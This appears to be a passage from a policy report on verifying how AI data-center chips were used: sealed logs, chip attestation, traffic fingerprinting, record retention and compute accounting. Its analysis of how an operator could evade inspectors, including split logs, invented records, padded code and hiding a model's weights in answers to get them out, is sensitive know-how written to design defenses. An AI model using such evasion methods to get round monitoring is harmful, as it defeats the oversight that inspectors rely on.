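Haber and Stornetta suggested that a company hash each document it creates, add the hash to a daily log, and have the log time-stamped at the close of business. A company rarely knows when it creates a document whether it will turn out to be incriminating, and by the time it finds out, it can no longer alter the document undetected. Similarly, an operator that sent off its roots every evening would have to commit to its account of day 5 before it knew that anyone would ask about it.

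The schedule for delivering roots has to be fixed in advance, or the operator could hold back a root until it had finished editing the records. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that an outsider would have to watch for late deliveries. An inspector who noticed one could ask about it the next morning, while staff still remembered the day and the monitoring system still had that day's readings.

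A time-stamp shows that a record existed by a certain date, but the operator could have written it earlier. Haber and Stornetta therefore call it evidence only that nobody backdated the document.

The recipient can be a newspaper's readers. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) describes how the company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, and shows a 2018 photograph of Haber with the current hash circled in The New York Times. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers copy. They estimate from their measurements and assumed prices that sixty daily roots would cost about 14 cents on a low-cost network. They say a blockchain is worth using mainly when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral recipient. A treaty would probably name one, which could give the operator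 a signed receipt for each root.

Someone may also eventually break the hash function behind a set of time-stamps, which would make all of them doubtful. Haber and Stornetta propose stamping the old certificates again with a newer function before that happens. Records kept for many years would need this.

### Two versions for two audiences

An operator could keep two logs and send one log's root to its regulator and the other's to a treaty inspector. Each log would pass every check described so far, because each is internally consistent. The Certificate Transparency standard says that its checks don't catch this, and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

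If a log's keeper gives different recipients different versions of the log, they can catch it by comparing root hashes. Crosby and Wallach have auditors pass the roots they receive to one another, or have the keeper publish them so that everyone gets the same one. At least one auditor has to be honest. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the effect of publishing a root by splitting a log of 10,000 events into two versions at each of ten points. Their checks caught all ten splits when a root was published and none when it wasn't.

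Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines record one another's latest hashes in their own logs, so that a rewritten log would contradict the others. That would help an inspector only if some of the other machines belonged to someone other than the cluster's operator.

Haber and Stornetta also describe a way to choose witnesses that the sender can't control. The document's own hash determines which k members of a large pool must sign and date it. A forger who wants only friendly witnesses has to keep trying new hashes until one happens to select them:

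expected number of tries = (1 / dishonest share of the pool)ᵏ

If half the pool is dishonest and k is 40, the forger needs about a trillion tries. Haber and Stornetta expected that the forger would also have to make each trial document plausible, but if every entry includes a random number, the forger can just change that number. At 200 trillion tries a second, forging an entry would take less than a hundredth of a second with 40 witnesses and around 200 million years with 100. A treaty with a dozen members couldn't supply 100 independent witnesses, so publishing the roots seems more practical.

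### What the built systems cost

Researchers have built and measured several tamper-evident logs, though none for an AI cluster's records. The newest design for heavy loads is Nitro, which Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues describe in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025). It records the requests that programs make to the Linux kernel and hashes them there before an intruder has time to interfere.

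| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crosby and Wallach's tree | 80 million system-log events | 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 with digital signing moved elsewhere |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder | Artificial logs of 10,000 agent actions | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging |
| Zhao and colleagues' Nitro | Seven stress tests on a 36-core virtual machine | Lost between 0 and 2.2 percent of log data, against 31 to 98 percent for an earlier tamper-evident system |

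Job histories would put little load on any of these, since Alibaba's 14 million jobs in six months average less than one a second. Telemetry is heavier. If each of 10,000 chips produced one entry a second containing all nine counters, the total would be just within the faster of Crosby and Wallach's two rates, which they measured on 2009 hardware. Signing one root a minute instead of every entry would reduce the load further.

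The data losses in the last row matter more than speed. If a logging system drops entries under load before hashing them, the log will pass every check despite the gaps. An inspector couldn't tell those gaps from deliberate omissions, so an operator would need to show how its logging system performs under its heaviest load.

Like Schneier and Kelsey's log, Nitro assumes that the attacker doesn't control the machine at first. It could protect an honest operator's records from a hacker or a rogue employee, but to protect an inspector from the operator, somebody would still have to send the hashes out.

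### Sealed and still wrong

These methods can expose backfilling and later editing, including the deletion of entries already covered by a root. They cannot show whether a record was already wrong or missing when the operator sealed the log.

If a user names a training job "customer inference" on day 3 and the operator sends out the root that evening, every later check will succeed, but the checks will prove only that the job had that label on day 3. The Sellafield workers' copied measurements would also have passed if the plant had sealed its spreadsheets at the end of each shift. The inspector still gains something, because the operator can no longer change its account of the job from customer inference to scientific simulation after seeing the power data.

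An unlogged job leaves no trace in the tree. An administrator could take 250 servers out of the scheduler and start a training run on them by hand, and a tree built from the remaining jobs would have no visible gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder doesn't try to provide completeness, since it can protect only the events that reach it. But comparing the logged GPU-hours with the cluster's capacity would show that 2,000 chips were unaccounted for. To hide that, the operator would have to seal a false entry the same day, perhaps one marking the servers as under repair.

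The operator could also seal a complete set of false records. It would run the real schedule on one machine, write a false log on another, and send out only the false log's roots. Comparing roots wouldn't reveal this, because every recipient would have the same one. But the operator would have to write the false log day by day and couldn't change an entry later, even if a customer's invoices or a former employee contradicted it.

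A root can't restore a lost log, either. If the operator says a fire destroyed its records, the inspector can tell from the roots that the records existed, but not what was in them. Somebody has to keep a second copy, and the operator may not want an outsider to hold it.

### Signed readings and attested chips

Rahman and Tajdari wanted the monitoring program checked as well as the telemetry signed, because signing a false power reading doesn't make it true. The chip would sign readings with a secret key that its manufacturer put there. If the operator changed a signed reading, the signature would no longer match.

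The software that collects the readings could still give the chip false values to sign. Attestation addresses this by having the chip hash the software it loads at startup and sign the result. The inspector then compares that hash with the published one for an approved version. A related feature, secure boot, makes the chip refuse to load unapproved software. Baker and colleagues say that some versions of these features are already common in AI chips because they protect the owner from hackers.

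Using them against the owner is much harder. Even with approved system software in place, inspectors would need a way to tell what code a chip was running when the operator was trying to disguise it. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, and they also want a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design. Chips that turn out to be insecure might have to be replaced.

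Attestation also moves the trust from the operator to the chip's maker. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own governments. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* cites a 2026 survey of ways to check chips during design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique is enough against a highly capable adversary. Once a chip has shipped, nobody can patch a flaw built into its silicon.

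Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using attestation to deal with unlogged events. An attested program would control everything the AI agents did, so an inspector could check that an unmodified recorder was running. They leave this to future work and note that a stolen attestation key would defeat it.

### Fingerprinting the traffic

Another approach avoids trusting the chips by watching the cables. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the inspector gets a hash of everything that enters or leaves a data center. Each connection to the outside world passes through a device that works as follows:

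1. It overwrites the parts of each data packet that the operator could use to hide a message, such as arbitrary connection numbers. The replacements come from a joint coin flip, in which each side commits to a number before either reveals its own.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can signal through their timing.
3. It hashes the contents in groups and sends only the hashes to the inspector, over an optical fiber.
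4. A splitter on that fiber, a passive piece of glass, gives the operator a copy of the light. The operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side built. The operator keeps the traffic itself. Later the inspector picks hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching queries and answers to a secure facility, which reruns the queries and checks that the hashes match. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, no matter how many records there are.

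This would be much better evidence for the operator of the 6,000 chips than a label in a job history. To support its claim that the chips were serving customers, the operator would have to produce sixty days of answers matching hashes the inspector already held. Rerunning a sample would also show how much of the chips' time those answers took.

The storage is affordable even in the designers' worst case, which assumes a separate hash for every word fragment that 100,000 chips produce. In a year, the inspector would store about 200 petabytes of hashes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and the operator about 1,260 petabytes of traffic. The designers estimate that drives for the traffic would cost about €22.5 million, under 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. On the same assumptions, the 6,000 chips would need about 12 petabytes of traffic storage for the sixty days. Hashing larger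 groups would greatly reduce the amount the inspector has to store.

The device is meant to stop an operator from secretly getting a forbidden model out of the building, but it doesn't monitor the computing, so the operator could still train one inside. The largest remaining leak is in the AI's answers. Reruns don't reproduce them perfectly, so the checks must allow small differences, and an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each word fragment. The designers calculate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could send out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. At the same rate per chip, the 6,000 chips would need about 77 days for that model, but only about 11 for a 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter. These figures assume that the operator controls every answer the chips produce. Software that makes reruns match exactly would remove most of this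 leak, and the designers point to recent progress on it.

The scheme also depends on guards and inspections to ensure that data cannot leave by another route, such as an unmonitored cable, a radio link or a drive that someone carries out.

No one has built the device. Its designers call the proposal conceptual and have run it only as a software simulation, at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical data-center link. Most of the parts already exist. The German stock exchange uses dozens of similar taps to record and time-stamp trades, and other researchers have built equipment that cleans up traffic at more than 100 gigabits a second. The designers expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months.

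## Which records would have to be kept, in what detail and for how long?

A sealed log protects only what the operator recorded and kept. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American state laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) require an operator to keep a record of what its chips did. Whether the evidence for the disputed sixty days survived would therefore depend mainly on default software settings.

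### What software keeps by default

According to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, the manual page for Slurm's database settings, Slurm never deletes job entries by default. Once an administrator sets a deletion period, Slurm discards old entries without saving a copy unless the administrator has also switched on archiving. Archive files go by default to /tmp, a directory that many Linux systems empty when they restart. Slurm keeps usage totals after it deletes individual jobs, under a separate deletion setting, so an inspector who arrived too late for the job entries might still learn how many GPU-hours each account had used.

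Sites that store job scripts will probably delete them first, because they take up a lot of space. In 2025 SchedMD's support staff suggested a shorter deletion period for these sites, in reply to *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table?*, a question from a Danish university. At the time, that meant deleting the job entries early too. The 2026 release lets administrators delete the scripts and keep the job entries, as Nielsen reports in *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*, so an inspector may find a complete list of jobs with nothing to show what they ran.

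Cloud companies also log what their customers' administrators do, such as starting and stopping servers:

| Record | Default period | Can the customer shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm job entries | No limit | Yes |
| Job entries in AWS's managed Slurm service | As long as the cluster exists | Yes |
| AWS's history of administrative actions | 90 days | No |
| Google Cloud's log of administrative actions | 400 days | No |
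| Google Cloud's application and data-access logs | 30 days | Yes |
| Prometheus telemetry | 15 days | Yes |

AWS's *How CloudTrail works* describes the 90-day history as immutable, but a longer record exists only if the customer sets one up. If the operator had rented the 6,000 chips from AWS, an inspector who asked within 30 days of the end of the dispute period would get the whole history, and one who asked after 90 days would get none of it. In AWS's managed Slurm service, job records last only as long as the cluster, according to *defaultPurgeTimeInDays*, so an operator could lose them all by shutting the cluster down.

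Google Cloud also lets customers lock a store of logs so that nobody can delete entries before a set date. An operator that locked its job history on the day it started a project would have much better evidence than one that kept the history on its own disks. When the cloud company is the operator, the lock is much weaker evidence, because the company being checked also runs the storage.

### What the law requires

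The EU comes closest to requiring such records. The AI Act makes companies document the computing resources and time used to train a general-purpose model. Companies can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply. Those that sign commit to keeping every version of this documentation until ten years after they put the model on the EU market. On the code's form, they also record the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, which they may estimate from computing resources.

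These are totals for a whole model. A company could fill in the form correctly and delete the job history behind the totals the next day. The form also doesn't cover idle chips, simulations, or a model trained in secret and never sold. The code tells companies to protect the documentation from "unintended alterations", which covers accidents but not deliberate changes by the company itself.

Once the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems take effect, providers of those systems will also have to keep automatic event logs for at least six months. Those logs cover what a system did for its users, so they would help show that a service was running but not how many chips it needed.

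California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. A company that redacts a published document to protect trade secrets must keep the full version for five years, which is the closest the law comes to a retention rule for technical records. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

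None of these duties specifies job histories, telemetry or checkpoints. An Illinois auditor could ask for them, but a company that had already deleted them on its usual schedule could not provide them. None of the three laws covers a company that runs a large cluster without training frontier models.

### A rule from the securities industry

American stockbrokers have long had the kind of record-keeping duty that AI operators lack. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker must create. Rule 17a-4 requires the broker to keep most of them for three or six years, with the first two years in an easily accessible place. An AI rule would need both parts, because a retention period is useless if the operator never made the record.

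Rule 17a-4 used to require brokers to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. In October 2022 the SEC added the option of ordinary storage, provided the system keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, identifies who made it, and can re-create the original record. The system must also check automatically that it has stored records completely and accurately, and the broker needs a backup. Either a senior officer or an outside company must have independent access to the records and promise to give them to the SEC if the broker doesn't.

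Slurm's database would fail this test because its transaction list misses direct edits to the database, and the site can set Slurm to delete the list automatically. An operator could fix most of these problems by sending every entry to a second system that its Slurm administrators can't change.

The SEC rule can't preserve records that never enter the system. In December 2021 the SEC fined JPMorgan's brokerage arm $125 million because employees had discussed business on their personal phones, in messages the firm hadn't saved. The equivalent on an AI cluster is a training run that an engineer starts by hand, outside the scheduler. The SEC can at least check a broker's trades against the other party's records, but when an AI operator uses its own chips, there may be no other party.

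### Disclosures every two weeks

The most detailed proposal for workload records comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development and wants companies to slow it down. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that AI companies should regularly report how they divide their computing among purposes, and that outside auditors should check the reports. The auditors would have to establish that the chips they can see did what the company claims, and that the company has no other chips. Lifland thinks nearly every plan for slowing AI development needs audited reports like these, because a company could break almost any rule on computing if nobody monitored it.

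Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out what a company would log. Every entry gives the chip type, the time window and the GPU-hours, and the rest depends on the kind of work:

| Workload | Further details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and datasets; the jobs and AI agents it started; the agent that started it, if any |
| Serving customers | Customer's login or access key, model, amount of text processed, transcript, and whether the work feeds into training |
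| Internal use of models | Access key, model, amount of text, transcript, whether the work feeds into training, and any AI research jobs it launched |
| Safety monitoring | Owner, model, amount of text, transcript, and the workloads it monitored |

The log leaves out transcripts if the company has promised not to retain the data.

The entry on whether customer work feeds into training supplies the most important information missing from the dispute over the 6,000 chips, since a scheduler doesn't record where a job's output went. But the company fills in this entry itself, so the auditor needs to test it. Dean and Larsen require the same entry for the company's internal use of its models, and they count generating training data as work on AI capabilities.

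AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the logged work into capabilities work and everything else. Work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen admit that this definition has many edge cases. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would err toward counting doubtful cases as capabilities work and would ignore work that uses very little computing. That makes the auditor's job easier, but it gives companies a reason to describe research as something else.

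The company would then publish its totals, perhaps every two weeks. In one invented example, capabilities research takes 64 percent of the computing, serving customers 19 percent and idle chips 7 percent. Idle time includes spare servers, breakdowns and new equipment that isn't yet running. Under this scheme, the operator in the dispute would have had to report 6,000 idle chips at least four times in sixty days, so it could hardly blame the figure on a single form that somebody forgot to update.

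Each report would also describe the method, the errors that the auditor couldn't resolve, and perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research. A random draw weighted by computing would pick the projects, so large ones would be hard to hide:

chance that the sample misses a project = (1 − its share of the computing)ⁿ

Here n is the number of draws. With 30 draws, a project that used a tenth of this computing would have about a 4 percent chance of being missed, and one that used a hundredth would have a 74 percent chance. The reports would have to continue for months to expose small projects.

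Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have a strong motive to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even during a slowdown. If that means 6 percent of all computing, the error would cover 600 of the operator's 10,000 chips. Over sixty days, 600 H100s at half their peak speed could do about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is well below the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, but above the 10²⁴-operation training limit in the proposed international agreement on superintelligence. An allocation report could therefore be precise enough for a rule about the largest models but too coarse for a stricter treaty.

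Even with an honest auditor, executives could lie, and employees could conspire without the executives' knowledge. A company could also drift into misreporting without deliberately lying, by outsourcing computing or relabeling capabilities research. Dean and Larsen want each report to deny these practices explicitly and to appear where false statements are punished, such as in a company's financial disclosures.

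Critics also dispute what the reports should be for. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, would rather restrict companies' internal use of their newest models than shift computing away from research, according to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026). That restriction would need similar records, since an inspector would have to know which model ran on which chips. In the post announcing the proposal, Larsen and Dean say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

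### A minimum standard

An allocation report records what a company says its chips did. To settle a dispute, an inspector also needs records that could contradict the company. The weaknesses of ordinary records suggest roughly this minimum:

| Record | What it should contain | Detail | Keep for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job history | Account, servers, chip serial numbers, times, final state, script, program fingerprints, model, whether the output feeds into training | Every job, including restarts | 10 years |
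| Server events | Faults, repairs, idle periods, replaced chips | Every event | 10 years |
| Chip telemetry | Nine standard counters plus the energy counter, matched to job numbers | Once a second | 2 years, then one reading a minute up to 10 years |
| Site power | Readings from a meter that an outsider controls | Four times a second | 10 years |
| Checkpoints | Hash, size, step number and job number; the order of the training data | Every checkpoint for the hash; one complete file a day | Hashes 10 years, files 2 years |
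| Customer service | Customer, model, amount of text, hashes of queries and answers | Every request | Hashes and totals 10 years |

The fields in the job history and server events let an inspector add up every server's hours without relying on labels. Serial numbers tie the entries to real chips, which matters if some of the machines on the shelves are replicas. One telemetry reading a second is the rate Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used. Four power readings a second leave a margin over the 3.4 that a meter with a sharp filter needs. After two years, the telemetry can safely be cut to one reading a minute, because energy counter readings a minute apart still show all the energy a chip used.

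How long to keep the records is a matter of judgment. Keeping job records for ten years would match the EU's rule for model documentation, so an inspector could check a company's declared training total against them for as long as the company must keep the declaration. Even ten years may be too short for a treaty, since nuclear inspectors in South Africa needed files that were about 15 years old. Two years of detailed telemetry would cover an annual inspection and a further year of dispute over its results.

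Companies would also have to agree on how to convert these records into a count of operations. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) that unclear accounting rules create loopholes, and their first principle is to count all the computing that a project used. When the paper was published, the only openly available guidelines came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The European Commission has since issued its own. Keeping the raw chip-hours, chip types and number formats would let an inspector recalculate the total if the accounting rules change.

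The operator should send an outsider a hash of each day's records at a fixed time. Hashes can't restore lost files, so the outsider should also hold an encrypted copy of the job history and server events, which are small. An inspector should keep the reference recordings for any power sensor, since flawed recordings could make Kimpson's detector fail without warning.

The standard also needs rules for deletion, because no operator will keep everything:

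- The operator files its deletion schedule in advance.
- It deletes whole periods for the entire cluster, never selected jobs or accounts.
- Each deletion leaves an entry that states what went, when, and on whose authority.
- An inspector's question stops all deletion for the period concerned.

The ban on deleting selected jobs is especially useful because a selective gap in the records would itself be a violation, so the inspector wouldn't have to prove a motive.

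### What the storage would cost

Nine readings a second at 4 bytes each come to 36 bytes per chip per second. For a cluster of 16,384 chips over a year:

16,384 chips × 36 bytes × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 1.86 × 10¹³ bytes, or about 19 terabytes

At about €18 a terabyte, the drive price estimated for the traffic-fingerprinting device, a year of telemetry would cost around €330 to store, and three copies would cost about €1,000. The chips would cost several hundred million dollars. Compression would shrink the archive, since Prometheus typically uses only one or two bytes per reading. Sixty days of uncompressed readings for the 6,000 disputed chips would fit on a 2-terabyte drive.

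Checkpoints take up much more space. Keeping one complete checkpoint a day for sixty days would take about 50 terabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters and 720 terabytes for one with a trillion. The drives would cost about €900 and €13,000. Hashes of every hourly checkpoint over the same period would take up 46 kilobytes.

Customers' conversations fall in between. If each of the 6,000 chips processed 1,000 tokens a second (a round figure for illustration) and each token took 4 bytes, sixty days of text would fill about 124 terabytes. Drives to hold it would cost a little over €2,000. Staff, security and audits would cost far more, so the price of storage is a weak argument against keeping the text.

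### Secrets, privacy and small operators

Companies have a better argument about trade secrets. A job history could show a competitor how many experiments a company runs, how large its next model is and roughly when it will be ready. Code and datasets would reveal even more. American companies once published much of this information. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* points out that OpenAI described the design, training and data of GPT-3 in 2020, and that Google published detailed results on how computing power affects capability in 2022. But companies became more secretive as competition grew, so their past openness doesn't show that they could open their records today without harm.

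Most of the minimum standard doesn't require operators to disclose their records. The operator keeps them, outsiders hold hashes and encrypted copies, and an inspector opens only the entries relevant to a dispute. Under a domestic regulator, professional auditors could check the parts that do require disclosure. An earlier proposal, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would give auditors the complete records of safety research and let them decide which parts a company may leave out when it publishes. This works less well between rival states, because an inspector who reads a job history can report it to a government that wants to catch up. Rival states would need a neutral facility for comparing records, and the operator would probably reveal totals long before it revealed code.

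Many businesses pay for a promise that the AI company won't keep their data, and European privacy law would make it hard to justify storing conversations for ten years. Dean and Larsen's exemption for such data lets companies keep that promise, but a dishonest operator could abuse it by labeling the output of all 6,000 chips as exempt and using it to train a model elsewhere.

Token counts and hashes would close part of this gap without requiring the operator to store the text of conversations. If the operator mixes a random number into each hash and gives that number to the customer, a customer that kept a copy of a conversation can later prove that it took place. An inspector could ask a sample of customers to do this, although some would refuse and others wouldn't have kept anything. An operator whose claim rested mostly on exempt traffic would then need other evidence, such as payments.

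The archive would also attract thieves. Extra checkpoints are the worst risk, because anyone who steals one has the model. An operator could keep them on disconnected drives, encrypt them, and divide the key between two people or organizations. It could also save complete checkpoints only once a week for its most sensitive models, though reruns would then take longer if an inspector wanted to test the training. Theft of telemetry and hashes would be much less dangerous, which is a reason to rely on them wherever they are enough.

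The fixed costs of staff and audits would burden small operators most. Storage is a minor expense even for them, as a cluster of 1,000 chips would need only about 1.1 terabytes a year for telemetry. Exempting small clusters would spare their operators these costs, but the right cutoff depends on the rule that the records support. At half their peak speed, about 640 H100s can do 10²⁵ operations in a year, and 64 can do 10²⁴. A treaty that set its limit at 10²⁴ operations would therefore have to cover clusters that a university department might own.

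An exemption also gives developers a reason to divide their work among many small sites or accounts. Seferis and Fist studied how cloud providers might catch customers who split or modify workloads to avoid regulation, and concluded in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that such detection is likely feasible. Their method depends on what the provider can observe, so it wouldn't help with small clusters that developers own. A fairer compromise would be to require every operator above a low cutoff to keep the records and send out the daily hash, which software can do automatically, and to reserve regular audits for the largest operators.

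## How would an inspector test the claim that a cluster was reassigned?

In a hypothetical case, an operator declares that a cluster of 16,384 H100-class chips, in 2,048 eight-chip servers, will stand idle for sixty days before an upgrade. The utility's meter shows that the site drew nearly full power throughout. The operator then says that it reassigned the chips and forgot to update the declaration. By its account, 4,096 ran weather simulations for a forecasting agency, and the other 12,288 served a finished language model to customers.

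Running 16,384 H100s for 60 days uses 23.6 million GPU-hours. At 35 percent of their peak rate, the chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The weather chips alone could have passed the threshold at 50 percent of peak, so the inspector needs to check the smaller claim too.

### Four explanations

- *True reassignment.* The chips did what the operator says.
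- *Honest record error.* The chips did permitted work, but the records describe it wrongly, perhaps because a software migration attached jobs to the wrong servers.
- *Mislabeled training.* The chips worked on a forbidden model, and users gave the jobs innocent labels when they started them. This includes genuine inference whose output went to train another model.
- *Invented records.* The chips worked on a forbidden model, and somebody wrote an innocent history afterward.

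Before looking at any logs, the inspector needs a rough idea of how likely each explanation is, which public information about the business can provide. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether a claimed use is plausible, and give the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulation. At $2 per H100-hour, a price they use in a cost estimate, the weather work in this case would have cost about $12 million. That would be plausible for a company with a forecasting contract but odd for one that has never sold a forecast. Avellar and Grunewald would similarly compare a customer's declared use with its registry filings and annual reports. They rate the method's effectiveness as low, because a sophisticated actor could set up or buy a front company in the right line of business.

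Suppose the inspector starts with 40 percent for true reassignment, 10 for honest error, 30 for mislabeled training and 20 for invented records.

### How much each record counts

A record is useful to the extent that one explanation makes it more likely than another does. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = chance of seeing the record if explanation A is true / chance of seeing it if explanation B is true

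The inspector multiplies the odds of A against B by this ratio to get the new odds. With four explanations, the inspector multiplies each starting percentage by the chance of seeing the record under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to 100.

The table does this for the 12,288 chips that supposedly served customers. All the percentages are invented, and each is conditional on the rows above it.

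| What the inspector finds | True reassignment | Honest error | Mislabeled training | Invented records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job history fills every server's hours, with labels that fit the story | 80 | 40 | 90 | 80 |
| Electricity meter shows busy chips | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Job history shows servers stopping one at a time | 80 | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| Customers' own invoices cover most of the claimed use | 70 | 60 | 5 | 5 |

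A consistent job history counts very slightly against the operator. Its likelihood ratio for true reassignment against mislabeled training is 80:90, or about 0.89, because a user who mislabels jobs on purpose has a reason to keep the labels consistent. The meter reading disproved the declaration that the chips were idle, but its likelihood ratio is one because busy chips are equally likely under all four explanations.

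The pattern of stops is more informative. One broken server halts a training run that spans thousands of chips, whereas copies of a customer-facing service fail separately. The figure for mislabeled training is 20 percent instead of nearly zero because a model that generates training data for another model also runs as separate copies. A forger could add realistic stops to an invented history but might not think to, so the figure for invented records is 50 percent. After this row, the probabilities are 62 percent for true reassignment, 6 for honest error, 13 for mislabeled training and 19 for invented records.

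The customers' invoices change the probabilities most. They are 14 times as likely if the cluster was truly reassigned as under either dishonest explanation. They raise the probability of true reassignment to 89 percent and lower the combined probability of the two dishonest explanations from 32 percent to about 3 percent.

That result depends heavily on the 5 percent in the last row. If the inspector thought that 20 percent of dishonest operators could find cooperative customers, the combined probability of the dishonest explanations would be about 12 percent. The operator should see the inspector's figures and have a chance to dispute each of them.

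Telemetry would add another row if the archive were detailed enough. At the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari published, a flag from their classifier has a likelihood ratio of about 32 in favor of training, but an archive with one reading a minute is too sparse to support that ratio.

### One database counts once

Multiplying ratios is valid only if each new record could have come out differently, given what the inspector already knows. Suppose the operator also hands over Slurm's list of server events, and it also shows servers failing one at a time. An inspector who multiplied by the same ratios again would cut the probability of mislabeled training from 13 percent to 4 percent without having learned anything. The event list and the job history are in the same database. If the entries are genuine, both lists describe the same stops, and if somebody invented one, the same person could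 have invented the other. The ratio for the second list is therefore close to one.

A monthly usage report that Slurm calculated from the job entries does not count as separate evidence from those entries, and neither does a letter from an accountant who read them. For any two records, the inspector can ask who would have had to lie, or what would have had to break, for both to be wrong. If one dishonest administrator or one failed disk could make both wrong, the two records count as one. Receipts from the company that replaced the broken servers count separately, because a forger would need that company's help.

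### When somebody made the record

A record's date affects how much the inspector can trust it, even if its contents stay the same. Suppose the job history in the table, with its separate stops, comes from an ordinary archive, and the inspector estimates a 50 percent chance that an invented history would look this good. If the operator had sent an outsider a hash of the history every night, a forger would have had to invent each day's faults that same day, and the chance might be 5 percent. If the history first appeared after the inspector's question, the forger could have tailored it to the question, and the chance might be 90 percent.

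| How the job history reached the inspector | True reassignment | Honest error | Mislabeled training | Invented records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an ordinary archive | 62 | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Sealed every night | 75 | 7 | 16 | 2 |
| First produced after the question | 54 | 5 | 11 | 30 |

Sealing nearly eliminates invented records, but mislabeled training goes up slightly because sealing doesn't expose false labels. A nightly copy sent to a hosting company would have about the same effect, unless the company was part of the fraud. An outsider's record helps against mislabeling only if the outsider wrote the entries itself, as a customer does when it records a payment.

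A late record isn't strong evidence of deception, because an honest operator can be slow. But exporting a job history takes minutes, so an operator that needs three weeks should be able to explain the delay.

### Accounting for the hours

Probabilities like these measure how believable the operator's story is. Compute accounting instead measures how much chip time the operator has left unexplained. Baker and colleagues describe this method in the most detail. If the inspector can verify enough of the declared work, too little chip time remains for a forbidden training run, and the inspector doesn't need to know how it was used. Scher and Thiergart describe the same argument and warn that it is hard to make with most ways of classifying work.

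How much the inspector has to verify depends on the rule. The table assumes that a hidden run would reach 50 percent of peak.

| Limit on operations | GPU-hours a hidden run needs | Share of the 23.6 million hours to verify |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (proposed treaty on superintelligence) | 0.56 million | 98 percent |
| 10²⁵ (AI Act) | 5.6 million | 76 percent |
| 10²⁶ (California's SB 53) | 56 million | None, because the cluster couldn't do this much in sixty days |

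Verifying every hour of customer service wouldn't quite rule out a hidden run at the AI Act's threshold, because the weather simulations took 5.9 million hours, slightly more than such a run would need.

To turn declared work into hours, Baker and colleagues use this formula:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Suppose invoices and sampled reruns confirm that customers used 80 trillion tokens on a model with 70 billion parameters. Serving a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of the figure for training, so the service needed about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If the chips ran at 20 percent of peak, this took 15.7 million chip-hours. After subtracting these and the hours spent on weather work, 2 million chip-hours remain unexplained, enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is well under the AI Act's threshold,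 but the operator could have broken the stricter treaty.

If the inspector assumes 40 percent utilization instead, the same tokens account for only 7.9 million hours. Nearly 10 million hours are then unexplained, enough for a hidden run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Baker and colleagues want the inspector to assume high utilization, so that an operator can't hide other work by claiming its software was slow. An honest operator with inefficient software would then fail the test. They suggest estimating what utilization is achievable in practice and offering the operator technical help to reach it. For work already done, the inspector can make this estimate by running the operator's own serving software on the same kind of chip and timing it.

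The operator might slow that software down on purpose before handing it over. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to inflate the computing that a job seems to need:

- *Claiming repeats.* The operator says it ran the same or nearly the same work many times. The inspector can look for near-duplicate queries and insist that they be rare.
- *Padding the code.* The code contains calculations that contribute nothing and that the operator never ran. They consider this the hardest to counter, and suggest searching for unused calculations with a compiler and an AI model that reads code.
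- *Choosing predictable answers.* The operator claims to have run a large model on queries whose answers a smaller one could predict. The inspector can ask for the large model's intermediate results as well as its answers.

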